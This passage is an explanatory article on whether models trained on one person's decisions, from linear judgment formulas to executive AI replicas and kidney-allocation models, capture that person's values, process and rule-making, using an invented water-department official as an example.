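# Do Models Trained on One Person's Decisions Learn That Person's Reasoning?

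## What is a model of one person's decisions, and what might it miss?

A model of one person's decisions, or an imitator, is a computer program that takes in a new case and outputs the answer that person would probably give. Its builders train or prompt it on a record of the person's past decisions, such as a loan officer's approvals or a judge's rulings. People can use it to predict the person's further decisions or to make decisions as that person would.

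Several fields are interested in models that imitate a person's decisions. Psychologists have fitted formulas to individual experts' judgments since the middle of the twentieth century, mostly to find out how those experts judge. Economists and computer scientists have asked how much a person's choices reveal about what that person values. Imitation also matters in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, because copying a trustworthy person seems to be one way to make a trustworthy AI. All these fields face the same difficulty, which is that a model can give the same answers as a person without reaching them the same way, and the record usually contains only the answers.

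An invented case illustrates the difficulty. Joan Pettifer decides hardship requests for a city water department, in which households that cannot pay their water bills ask the city to cancel the debt. She has decided about 6,000 of them in eleven years. Each file holds an application form (income, household size, months behind on the bill, any earlier grants), usually a letter, sometimes a doctor's note, and her decision to grant or refuse. In about a third of the files, she has added a line or two of explanation. She is about to retire, and the department wants to train an imitator on the files.

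### Three ways to build an imitator

The oldest method is to fit a formula. An analyst turns each file into a row of cues. A cue is a recorded piece of information about a case, such as the number of months behind. The formula multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose that for Pettifer the fit comes out like this, with a doctor's note counting as 1 if there is one and 0 if there is not:

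score = 3 × (children under five) + 2 × (doctor's note) + 1 × (months behind) − 2 × (earlier grants)

The answer is "grant" when the score is 4 or more. A household with one small child, two months of arrears and one earlier grant scores 3 + 0 + 2 − 2 = 3, so it gets no grant. With a doctor's note, the same household would score 5 and get one.

Nobody asks Pettifer for these weights. A computer finds them by trying values and adjusting them until the formula fits her recorded decisions as well as it can. In the common version, logistic regression, the formula gives a probability instead of a flat yes or no:

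P(grant) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score − 4))

The household above then has a 27% chance of a grant without the note and a 73% chance with it. The computer chooses the weights and threshold that make Pettifer's actual decisions as probable as possible. The result is a value model, a formula or learned function that scores options by how much weight a person gives to each consideration. It is convenient because anyone can read the weights and argue with them. But anything the analyst did not turn into a cue, including nearly everything in the applicant's letter, has no effect on the answer.

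Fine-tuning allows the model to use the text of the letters. It starts with a language model, which has already learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The department feeds in the text of an old request, compares the model's prediction with what Pettifer decided, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make her decision more probable. It repeats this across the files, often more than once. If the files include her lines of explanation, the model also learns to produce explanations that sound like hers. Whatever it has learned about Pettifer is spread across millions or billions of numbers, so no one can look up the weight on a doctor's note as they could in the formula.

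Prompting does not change those internal numbers. The department places some of the old files in the prompt, the text that a language model receives before it answers, then adds the new request and an instruction to decide it as Pettifer would. Six thousand files may be too many to include, in which case a search program selects the ones most similar to the new request, and how that program measures similarity becomes part of the imitator. Prompting is cheap, and the department can swap files in and out at any time. But where the files offer no guidance, the answer has to come from the model's general training, which covers officials in general but not Pettifer.

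### Four things an imitator might copy

Suppose the department holds back 500 files from training, runs its imitator on them, and finds that the imitator matches Pettifer's decision on almost every one. The imitator can evidently reproduce her decisions, at least for requests like the ones she used to get. That is enough for some purposes. For example, a finance officer deciding how much money to set aside for next year's grants doesn't need to know why Pettifer grants them.

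However, a program can often agree with her without having learned anything about what she cares about. If she refuses nine requests in ten, a program that refuses every request will agree with her 90% of the time.

An imitator might also copy what Pettifer cares about, which means copying her weights on values. Pettifer wants small children to have running water and sick people to be safe, and she also thinks it unfair to make careful payers cover for careless ones. Her weights are the rates at which she trades these off, such as how many earlier grants she will overlook for the sake of a newborn. An imitator can score high on the 500 files without having these weights right. Suppose almost every doctor's note in the files came from one clinic for infants, so that notes and small children nearly always appeared together. A formula that gave 5 points for the child and none for the note would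 then give nearly the same answers as the formula above, which gives 3 for the child and 2 for the note. The department would discover the difference when a kidney clinic opened and elderly patients began sending in notes. For a dialysis patient with no children at home, three months behind and with no earlier grants, the formula above gives a score of 5 and the other gives 3. The decision on the patient's water bill would then depend on a difference that the old files could hardly reveal.

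Suppose the weights are right and Pettifer agrees with every number. They are useful only once someone has established the facts of the case, and she spends much of her working day doing that. She looks at the meter readings before she opens the letter. If consumption has jumped, she suspects a leak and sends a repair crew. If two people seem to be using enough water for six, she telephones them. She skips the paragraph in which applicants thank the department. She keeps difficult files overnight and sometimes changes her mind in the morning. All this is her decision process, meaning the steps a person takes to reach a decision: what they notice, ignore, compare, look up and reconsider. Process fidelity is the degree to which a model reaches its answers by the same steps as the person, as distinct from whether it gives the same answers.

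A value model can have the right weights but no process fidelity. Suppose a billing error adds three months of arrears to every account on a street, and eleven households write in. Pettifer sees eleven nearly identical figures and calls the billing office. The formula uses her weights but takes the arrears as given, so it may well recommend grants for debts that nobody owes. Process fidelity is harder to judge in a language model. It may well produce a sentence about checking the meter readings because the files contain such sentences, whether or not the readings affected its answer.

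The last thing is rule-making, which means setting a general standard for future cases, including cases unlike any decided before, and revising it when it works badly. Pettifer has done this only a handful of times. In her fourth year, after a hard winter, she wrote a rule that the city would cancel the extra charge on any bill that a burst pipe had pushed up, whatever the household's income. Within months landlords were claiming this relief for empty buildings they had left unheated, so she narrowed the rule to occupied homes.

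An imitator could handle each burst-pipe file by exactly the steps Pettifer used and still be unable to write or repair a rule. Unlike a decision, which settles one household's bill, a rule changes what other people do next, so Pettifer had to guess at requests that nobody had made yet. To repair the rule, she had to notice that she had guessed wrong about landlords. An imitator would also have much less to learn from, because the department has thousands of her decisions but perhaps four of her rules, and she threw away the drafts.

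So a model can match a person's decisions without having learned the right weights, have the right weights without following the person's process, and follow that process without being able to make rules. Nor does a wrong prediction show that the model has failed to learn the person's reasoning. Pettifer may refuse a request on a tired Friday that she would have granted on Monday, and a model that had copied her usual reasoning perfectly would then give a different answer from the one on file.

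### Who builds imitators now

Researchers have built models of individual judges. Others have worked on patient preference predictors, which estimate the treatment an incapacitated patient would have chosen, and on digital twins, which are language models that receive extensive data about one real person and answer new questions as that person. The versions that newspapers cover are mostly of company executives. Axios' *Executives love to clone themselves* named LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and Zoom chief executive Eric Yuan among those who had made replicas. It described how executives upload their writings, speeches, interviews and even meetings to start-ups that turn the material into chatbots and video avatars.

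Some companies use these replicas routinely. Jeremy Allaire, who runs the stablecoin company Circle, fed an AI agent his podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I’m not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). He first used it to draft text, then opened it to his more than 1,000 employees, who can talk to it before they bring something to him. Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, has said that some teams made a "Dara AI" and rehearse presentations on it before giving them to him, as Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026) reports. The crypto exchange Coinbase has tested agents modelled on two former executives, one of which gives staff feedback on documents and strategies, according to The Block's *Coinbase tests AI agents that offer high-level feedback to staff*.

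Meta's version of Mark Zuckerberg has had the most attention. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a reprint of a Financial Times report from April, described an animated character in early development. Meta was training it on Zuckerberg's mannerisms, tone, public statements and recent thinking on company strategy, and a person familiar with the project said it could offer employees conversation and feedback. Zuckerberg also has a "CEO agent", which people sometimes confuse with the character. The agent is an assistant that fetches answers he used to get through several layers of staff (Ottino and Uzzi, *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, 2026), and it isn't meant to stand in for him.

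None of these accounts describes a replica with the power to approve or refuse anything. The closest example to an official appearance is at Customers Bank, where an AI version of the chief executive, Sam Sidhu, delivered prepared remarks for part of an earnings call, according to *AI CEO Clones Are Here* (2026) from SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals. *ESW Publishes Guidance on Executive AI Digital Twins* (2026), a company announcement published by IT Business Net in November, presents this limit as a selling point, with the twin supplying a leader's criteria and a person making every decision.

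Employees can still defer to advice from a replica of the boss. If Allaire's agent gives a discouraging response to a proposal, the employee may never take it to Allaire, and the response then has the effect of a rejection. Kenny Pyle, an analyst at SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow when the clone and the employee's own manager disagree. Paul Armstrong, in *Should you build an AI clone of your CEO?*, objects to cloning a CEO at all because it hands judgment to a system that nobody can hold responsible. He wants a named human to be responsible for any output that affects a person's job, the company's money or its direction. He also recommends checking whether the same question gets the same answer when rephrased a week later, which is a sensible minimum test for any system meant to represent one person's judgment.

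Armstrong writes that Meta's character has learned from Zuckerberg's past decisions, but the Financial Times report does not mention decisions among the training material. Most of these replicas draw mainly on what an executive has said in interviews, speeches and posts. That material is good for copying a voice and professed priorities, but it is a poor record of which proposals the executive turned down, and an even poorer record of how the executive reached those decisions. Ottino and Uzzi point out that a chief executive who hears things through other people also hears their objections, such as a colleague's reminder that the company tried the same thing three years ago. Those objections are part of how the executive decides, and few of them will appear in podcast interviews.

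The uses also have different requirements. A team rehearsing for Khosrowshahi needs a fair guess at his reactions. Sensay, a start-up in the Straits Times article, plans to make AI versions of departing employees that stay on as a kind of consultant, so they would have to handle problems that came up after the employee left. The water department needs still more, because its imitator would take over Pettifer's job and have to write the next burst-pipe rule. Before handing over the files, the department would want to know whether a model that gives her answers has learned how she reasons or only a simpler set of weights that usually produces the same answers, and whether anything in the 6,000 files could show which.

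## Why can a simple formula predict an expert without describing how the expert thinks?

Psychologists faced the water department's question decades ago, using weighted sums much like Pettifer's, which they called linear formulas. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), traces the idea to Henry Wallace, later the US vice-president, who suggested in 1923 that linear formulas could show what was on a corn judge's mind. The formulas predicted experts' judgments well and were often more accurate than the experts themselves. Neither result shows that an expert thinks by multiplying and adding.

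### Fitting a formula to a judge

Hoffman (1960) set out the method in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*. The judge rates a hundred or so cases from the cues alone, so the judge and the formula have the same information. The researcher then fits the formula's weights to those ratings. Hoffman measured the fit by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall in perfect proportion.

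In one example, two people rated the intelligence of 100 others from nine cues. The best formula for Judge 15 correlated 0.95 with that judge's ratings, and the best formula for Judge 18 correlated 0.83. Both judges rated the same profiles again several days later, and the correlation between the two rounds was 0.88 for Judge 15 and 0.84 for Judge 18. No formula can predict the part of a rating that the judge would not repeat. Once Hoffman allowed for that, the formulas accounted for essentially all the repeatable variation in Judge 15's ratings but missed about 18% of it in Judge 18's.

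Hoffman also asked the judges to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. Judge 18's points came close to the fitted weights. Judge 15's differed noticeably on three cues, even though the formula predicted Judge 15's judgments almost perfectly.

A psychologist whom Hoffman calls D used eight personality scores to judge how sociable people were, and gave a more elaborate account of the process. D reported looking for an overall pattern, paying most attention to extreme scores, and treating some scores as pairs that mattered only when both were very high or very low. Hoffman turned this description into a formula that multiplied the paired scores and gave less weight to scores near the average. Its results correlated 0.88 with D's ratings, compared with 0.91 for a plain weighted sum. Hoffman suggested that people may like to think of themselves as more complex than they are, though he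 admitted that one psychologist was weak evidence. D's account may also have been right, and Hoffman may have translated it badly into a formula.

Hoffman did not conclude that D was adding up scores, because different calculations can give the same answers. If two cues, X and Y, are always positive, the formulas X + Y and √(X² + 2XY + Y²) always give the same number, so ratings alone cannot show which one a judge is using. Hoffman compared this to a problem in mineralogy. Calcite and aragonite are both calcium carbonate, so chemical analysis gives the same result for both, but optical tests show that their crystal structures differ. Mineralogists call calcite that has formed from aragonite a paramorph. Hoffman therefore called his formulas "paramorphic" representations, meaning that they match a judge's answers without any claim to match the mental steps. This level of description is enough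 for prediction, and Hoffman thought it was enough for science, but it does not test process fidelity.

### When the formula is more accurate than the expert

In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether such a formula could outperform the judge it was modeled on. He used data that the psychologist Paul Meehl had collected on 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had 11 scores from a personality questionnaire, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, and a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis, which was then the term for disorders in which patients stay in touch with reality. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists, some of them trainees, saw only the scores and rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed the pattern among the scores mattered. If they were right,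 adding up the scores should work badly.

Goldberg fitted a separate formula to each clinician's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then checked how well the clinicians and the formulas predicted the diagnoses. The clinicians' correlations with the diagnoses averaged 0.28 (ranging from 0.14 to 0.39), and the formulas' averaged 0.31 (0.16 to 0.43). Of the 29 formulas, 25 were more accurate than the clinicians they came from, and the other four were behind by at most 0.01. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients' profiles and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the clinicians in 72% of comparisons.

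Goldberg argued that a formula can beat the clinician whose ratings supplied its weights because people are inconsistent. A bored or tired clinician will rate the same profile differently on different days, and these random errors can only reduce accuracy. The formula keeps the clinician's general tendency and drops the errors. Another of his results fits this explanation. When Goldberg averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings for each patient, most of the random errors cancelled out, and the average rating correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses. A formula fitted to the average ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33, presumably because few random errors were left to remove.

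### Weights that hardly matter

Robyn Dawes at first offered much the same explanation, that the formula extracts an expert's sound principles and leaves out the lapses. He retracted it in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972), writing "I was wrong." If a formula succeeds because it contains an expert's principles, the expert's weights should work better than random weights. Dawes had a research assistant generate 10,000 formulas with random weights for each of several tasks. The formulas kept only the direction of each cue's effect, so that better past grades, for example, always counted in a student's favour. Dawes also tried putting the cues on a common scale and giving them all the same weight.

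The table shows the correlation between each method's predictions and the true outcome in five tasks, as Dawes reported in 1979. Where a method involved many judges or random formulas, the figure is the average correlation across them.

| Task | Judges | Formulas fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
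| Student grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Equal weights beat the judges' weights in all five tasks. Random weights did about as well as the judges' or better in four tasks, and did worse only in the one with the ellipses. So a formula's success in beating its expert is poor evidence that it has captured the expert's particular skill.

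Weights matter so little because different weighted sums of the same cues tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a judge rates cases by exactly X + 2Y, where X and Y are unrelated cues on the same scale. A formula that reverses their importance, 2X + Y, will still correlate 0.80 with the judge's ratings. If the two cues have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the formula will correlate 0.93 with the ratings. A model could therefore reverse the person's priorities and still predict their ratings well. Dawes concluded in 1972 that linear formulas were extremely useful for making decisions but "lousy models of human judgment", because they fit almost any data.

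The ellipse task shows that a sum can also approximate a rule that is not a sum. The experimenters gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. A plain sum of the three features still correlated 0.97 with those values. Sums approximate other rules well when increasing a cue always moves the answer in the same direction, and errors in measuring the cues make the true rule look even more like a sum. Sums do worse when the meaning of one cue depends on another. For example, high water use is normal in a household of six but suspicious in a household of one, so no single weight on water use works for both.

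With enough cases, fitted weights can still reveal something about what influenced an expert's judgments. Ganzach (2000), in *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment*, fitted linear formulas both to the clinicians' ratings in Meehl's data and to the actual diagnoses. Comparing the formulas showed that the clinicians gave too much weight to signs of illness, though it doesn't establish how they combined the scores.

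The formulas also depend on people to supply the cues. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded what they saw, and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. The doctors knew what to look for, but the formula does not explain how they found it.

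### Separating noise from unmodelled reasoning

A formula that leaves out part of an expert's judgment may be leaving out mistakes, or it may be leaving out good reasoning that does not fit a weighted sum. The lens model, which grew out of the psychologist Egon Brunswik's work, gives a way to tell these apart. It uses two linear formulas with the same cues. A researcher fits one to the expert's judgments and the other to the true outcomes, and then combines the results in this equation:

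r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- r is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between the expert's judgments and the true outcomes.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from a weighted sum of the cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the formula fitted to the expert.
- G is the correlation between the answers of the two formulas. It is high when the expert's weights work much like the best weights.
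- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if, when the expert rates a case higher than the expert's formula does, the outcome also tends to be higher than the outcome formula predicts.

The square roots measure how much each formula leaves unexplained. If the formula replaces the expert, it predicts its own answers perfectly, so Rs becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The formula's accuracy is therefore G·Re.

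An invented expert might have G = 0.9, Re = 0.7, Rs = 0.8 and C = 0. Because C is 0, the part of the expert's judgments that the formula leaves out doesn't help predict the outcome. The expert's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.504, and the formula's is higher, at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

Suppose the expert also notices something that a weighted sum cannot express. The two square roots are about 0.714 and 0.6, and their product is about 0.43, so each 0.1 of C adds about 0.043 to the expert's accuracy. The expert is as accurate as the formula when C is about 0.29, and above that, replacing the expert with the formula makes the decisions less accurate. Rs stays at 0.8 throughout, so someone who had only the expert's decisions would see the same imperfect fit whether the formula was removing noise or good judgment.

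In Goldberg's data, the typical clinician had G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08. With the other values unchanged, C would have had to be about 0.13 for the clinician to match the formula. The clinicians saw only the 11 scores, so their positive C could not have come from extra information. On average, they got something right that a weighted sum of the scores missed, but not enough to make up for their inconsistency.

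An expert may use reasoning that the formula leaves out even when C is zero. The expert could apply an intricate private rule in every case, and C would still be zero if the rule were unrelated to the outcome. To detect such a rule, a researcher would have to check whether the expert's judgments are consistent, as Hoffman did by asking his judges to rate the same profiles twice.

### How often the formula wins

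*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined lens-model results from 259 task settings. The judges' average accuracy was 0.55, and that of the formulas fitted to them was 0.64. The formulas' advantage was 0.11 for novices but only 0.01 for experts. Average C was 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. The formulas' advantage was also smaller when judges had to work out the cues for themselves, as Pettifer does, than when researchers gave them the values.

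The experts' higher C is hard to interpret. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that C can be above zero because a judge uses cues in a non-linear way or because the judge knows something the researchers did not record. Many of the experimental papers gave no value for C, so Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero, which they considered reasonable given how the experiments had generated their data. The average C is therefore a poor measure of how much unmodelled reasoning people use in ordinary work.

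Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, left out studies in which judges received feedback or a chance to learn. Across 52 tasks from 35 studies, the formula did better than the judge in 42. The average gain was 0.07, again smaller for experts (0.03) than for novices (0.12). But when they corrected for measurement error, using a slightly smaller set of studies, the gain rose to 0.23 and was no longer smaller for experts. It is fairly clear that these formulas usually help a little, but unclear whether experts benefit less than novices.

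Whether a formula predicts better than the expert it models can depend heavily on how the analyst scales the cues. Dawes describes a study in which Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt, using five financial ratios. Libby found that 77% of the officers beat the formulas fitted to their own predictions. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, so Goldberg rescaled them and refitted the formulas to the same predictions. After this change, 72% of the formulas beat the officers.

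### Evidence that the clinicians were not just adding

For years, researchers found very little non-linear judgment in Meehl's data, and Yoav Ganzach thought this was because they were using the wrong formulas. His *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995) added a measure of scatter, which is how far a patient's scores spread around their average. The new formulas fitted the clinicians' judgments better than linear ones. For example, if two scales are equally important, and one patient scores 70 on both while another scores 90 and 50, a weighted sum is the same for both patients. But a clinician who thinks one alarming score is enough will rate the second patient as more disturbed.

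*Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists* (Ganzach, 1997) found a statistically significant effect of scatter in 25 of the 29 clinicians. All of them gave extra weight to the more pathological scores. The effect was stronger among the 13 staff psychologists than among the 16 trainees, although the two groups had nearly the same linear weights and were equally accurate. Ganzach attributed the difference to professional training that directs attention to illness. If that is right, training had changed how these people judged, and comparing their linear weights would not have shown the change.

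A test based on prediction would probably have missed the role of scatter too. The linear formulas explained an average of 58% of the variation in a clinician's ratings, and adding scatter raised that by about one percentage point. An engineer trying to improve an imitator's score might reasonably drop such a small term. Ganzach acknowledged another explanation, that clinicians may have treated each high score as more serious than its number indicated and then added the scores as usual. He preferred his own account because it was simpler, but the ratings did not show which was right.

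At least some of this non-linear judgment was sound. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, took two scatter rules from the clinicians' ratings, one for the psychotic scales and one for the neurotic scales, and used them to predict the diagnoses. Adding them to the best known linear formula raised its correlation with the diagnoses from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. The rules helped because, under the diagnostic system of the time, a single strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so the highest score deserved extra weight. The linear formulas had beaten most of the clinicians without taking this into account. The clinicians who relied most on the scatter rules also tended to have the highest C.

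### Judgments with no outcome to check

Ganzach had the hospital diagnoses, so he could show that the clinicians' rules were sound. Without an outside measure of success, researchers can calculate only Rs, not r, G, Re or C. Karelaia and Hogarth had to exclude studies without one. Only four of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 52 tasks used another person's judgment as the standard.

The early researchers knew about this gap. Goldberg intended his method for situations where nobody had good records of outcomes, such as a suicide prevention centre, and thought it reasonable to expect the same advantage there. In *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, Camerer (1981) argued that formulas would slightly improve judgments under almost any realistic conditions, so people could use them "blindly" where outcome data were missing. This argument is fair for suicide risk, because a caller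 either attempts suicide or does not, whether or not the centre finds out. It is much weaker for decisions about which things matter more, where there may be no outcome to predict, recorded or not.

A dispute in Denver involved both kinds of question. In 1974 the city's police wanted a new type of bullet, and opponents said it would cause worse injuries. According to Dawes, the researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The experts could estimate how likely a bullet was to stop an attacker or cause serious injury, but they could not measure how much an injury should count against an officer's safety. The policymakers could not agree on that either, so Hammond and Adelman weighted each consideration equally, and the city accepted the bullet that scored highest. The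 equal weights were an acceptable compromise, but no later count of injuries could have proved them correct.

Pettifer's decisions are mostly of this second kind, as are choices about which patient should get a donated kidney. Suppose her formula predicts a refusal for a request that she granted after reading the letter. She may have been tired, or the letter may have given her a good reason that wasn't among the formula's cues. A researcher could look up a psychiatric patient's diagnosis, but no file shows whether a family deserved to have its water bill cancelled.

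The department could have her decide fifty old files again, with her original decisions removed. If she often reversed herself, some of the formula's disagreements with her would probably be noise, and its steadiness might be an improvement. If she repeated decisions that the formula got wrong, the formula would be missing something she consistently relied on. That could be a sensible exception for families in danger or a grudge against a particular landlord, and the department would have to ask her which.

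## Can different ways of reasoning leave the same record of choices?

Different ways of reasoning can easily leave the same record of choices, as research on who should receive a donated kidney shows. In these studies, people see pairs of invented patients and choose which one should get the kidney. As with Pettifer's grants, there is no correct answer to check against. But the researchers also interviewed some people about how they chose, asked others the same questions on different days, and tried to build a model that reproduces people's steps as well as their answers.

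### Three routes to the same patient

In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the US public. The participants imagined they were on a hospital committee writing rules for allocating kidneys. They said which facts about a patient should count, then chose between the patients in three pairs and explained their reasons.

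In one pair, patient A would gain five more years of life than patient B, had one more dependent and was a normal weight. Patient B was heavier but had waited two years longer and would be able to work more hours. Fourteen of the 20 chose A. One of them, P4, dismissed working hours and waiting time, and the remaining factors all favoured A. P15 counted three points for A and two for B, and added that dependents and years of life deserved extra weight. P18 thought the two-year difference in waiting time was too small to matter and decided by years of life. A record of choices would show only that all three picked A.

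Psychologists call shortcuts like these heuristics, which are methods that ignore some of the available information. Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear rules, so a feature's effect was not proportional to its size. P18 considered only whether a patient had any dependents, because a parent's death would cause enormous suffering whether there was one child or two. Some participants counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

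When the choice was hard, four people gave each patient points, and eight chose based on a single feature. Points can be weighted, but the simplest method, tallying, is to count how many features favour each patient. Seven people ignored small differences in features they otherwise cared about. Two people considered a patient's dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young.

Some participants had no settled method. Four changed their minds during the interview about whether a feature mattered. One first said that working hours should be irrelevant, then began treating them as a sign of how well the patient would live after the transplant. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some of them said that more information could change their answer. When the interviewers described five strategies, many participants said that weighting each feature came closest to what they did. They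 could say which features weighed more, but not by how much.

These accounts may be inaccurate, since people can invent reasons after they choose, and three choices per person are too few to show whether someone follows the method they describe. But the interviews show that one answer can come with several quite different explanations, and a longer record of answers would not always distinguish between those explanations.

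Suppose two people choose between pairs of patients using three yes-or-no facts about each patient: whether they have dependents, would gain more than ten years of life, and have waited more than five years. The first person checks the facts in that order and decides on the first one that differs between the patients. The second gives 4 points for dependents, 2 for years of life and 1 for waiting, then compares the totals. Because 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1, the two people agree on every possible pair. The first person often decides without reading the waiting time. An observer could discover this by watching which facts each person looked up, but not from any number of their choices.

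### People who reverse their own choices

Keswani and colleagues took two of their three pairs of patients from an earlier study, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which many people changed their answers to those pairs from one day to another. Participants saw 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features in a different order to make the pairs harder to recognise.

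Three of the six pairs were easy, and people gave their usual answer to those about 99% of the time. On the three hard pairs, people in the larger of the two studies departed from their usual answer 12–14% of the time. Only 5 of 52 participants never changed their answer to any pair.

People took longer when they departed from their usual answer, so haste does not seem to explain the inconsistency. They were also less consistent when the weights fitted to their choices gave the two patients similar scores. This is a problem for anyone training a model to imitate a person, because the close calls that reveal the most about where the person's preference switches from one patient to the other are also the ones they answer least dependably. Some participants may have been indifferent between the two patients, in which case different answers on different days would be consistent with fixed values.

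Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, not much more than models of different people, which agreed about 74% of the time. One session has too few choices to determine a model precisely. Even when the researchers simulated a person who always applied one fixed rule, that person's models agreed only about 88% of the time. More than half of the apparent change in real people's views could therefore have come from the fitting.

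In a larger experiment, *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied why people change their answers. The 404 people analysed, who had all completed at least three sessions, changed their answers to repeated pairs 6–20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers also trained small neural networks on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the people who changed most than for those who changed least, with change measured both in their answers and in the models fitted to each session.

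In some people's fitted models, fewer features mattered as the sessions went on. These people may have been getting tired and looking only at the feature they cared about most, or they may have been working out what they really thought. An imitator should ignore the effects of fatigue but follow a considered change of view. The choices are consistent with both explanations, so the researchers concluded that they would also need people's reasons.

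### A model that edits first and compares second

One of the people interviewed about kidneys worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process". Cousins, Keswani and colleagues tried to address this worry in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025, revised 2026). Their model assumes that people first edit each feature, for example by ignoring past crimes or treating any number of dependents as the same, and then compare the patients on the edited features.

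The model rests on four assumptions, or axioms, about the probability that someone chooses one patient over another:

- The order in which the patients appear makes no difference. If the chance of choosing A over B is 70%, the chance of choosing B over A is 30%.
- The chance of choosing A over C can be worked out from the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some other possible patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability. This is a technical condition that the proof needs.
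- If two of a patient's features change, the combined effect can be worked out from the effect of changing each one alone.

Cousins and colleagues prove that anyone who satisfies all four must choose as if by this formula:

P(A over B) = σ( Σᵢ [hᵢ(Aᵢ) − hᵢ(Bᵢ)] )

Here Aᵢ is patient A's value on feature i, such as three dependents, and hᵢ is the editing rule that turns this value into points. The formula subtracts B's points from A's on each feature and adds up the differences. The S-shaped function σ converts the total into a probability, and a total of zero gives 50%.

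Logistic regression, the method behind Pettifer's formula, is a special case of the two-stage model in which every editing rule is a straight line, so three dependents always add three times as many points as one. The full model also allows steps and curves. A further version relaxes the fourth axiom so that one feature can change the editing rule for another, as age did for the people who counted dependents only when the patient was young.

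### A decider who counts any dependents as one point

To test the model on cases where they knew the true method, Cousins and colleagues simulated five deciders that use shortcuts people had described in the interviews. One gives a point to the patient who would gain more years of life, a point to each patient with any dependents, and a point to each patient who has waited more than six years. It then subtracts patient B's points from patient A's, adds a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and chooses A if the result is above zero.

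Suppose patient A would gain 12 years, has 3 dependents and has waited 2 years, while patient B would gain 8 years, has 1 dependent and has waited 7 years. Both get a point for dependents. A gets another for years of life, and B gets another for waiting. They tie at two points each, so A's chance is 50%.

If A had only 1 dependent, nothing would change. With no dependents, A would be one point behind and would win only if the random number were above 1, which happens about 16% of the time.

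A linear model cannot reproduce this pattern, because each dependent must shift the log-odds (the quantity that logistic regression adds up) by the same amount. The table shows two attempts, one that gives the right answers for 0 and 3 dependents and one that gives them for 0 and 1.

| A's dependents | Simulated decider | Line that is right at 0 and 3 | Line that is right at 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
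| 3 | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% | 84% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The first line halves A's chance when A has one dependent instead of three, a difference that the decider ignores. The second line makes the same difference almost conclusive. A line fitted to many choices would fall between these two and make smaller errors of both kinds. An editing rule with a single step, which gives 0 points for no dependents and 1 point for one or more, fits all four rows.

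### What an accuracy score leaves open

Cousins and colleagues compared the two-stage model with logistic regression and several other methods on data from 55 of Boerstler and colleagues' participants. They left out the six repeated pairs, trained a separate model on 70% of each person's remaining choices and tested it on the other 30%. They did the same for the five simulated deciders. The table gives the average share of choices each model predicted correctly.

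| Deciders | Logistic regression | Two-stage model |
|---|---|---|
| 15 people, first kidney study | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 40 people, second kidney study | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| 5 simulated deciders | 0.85 | 0.89 |

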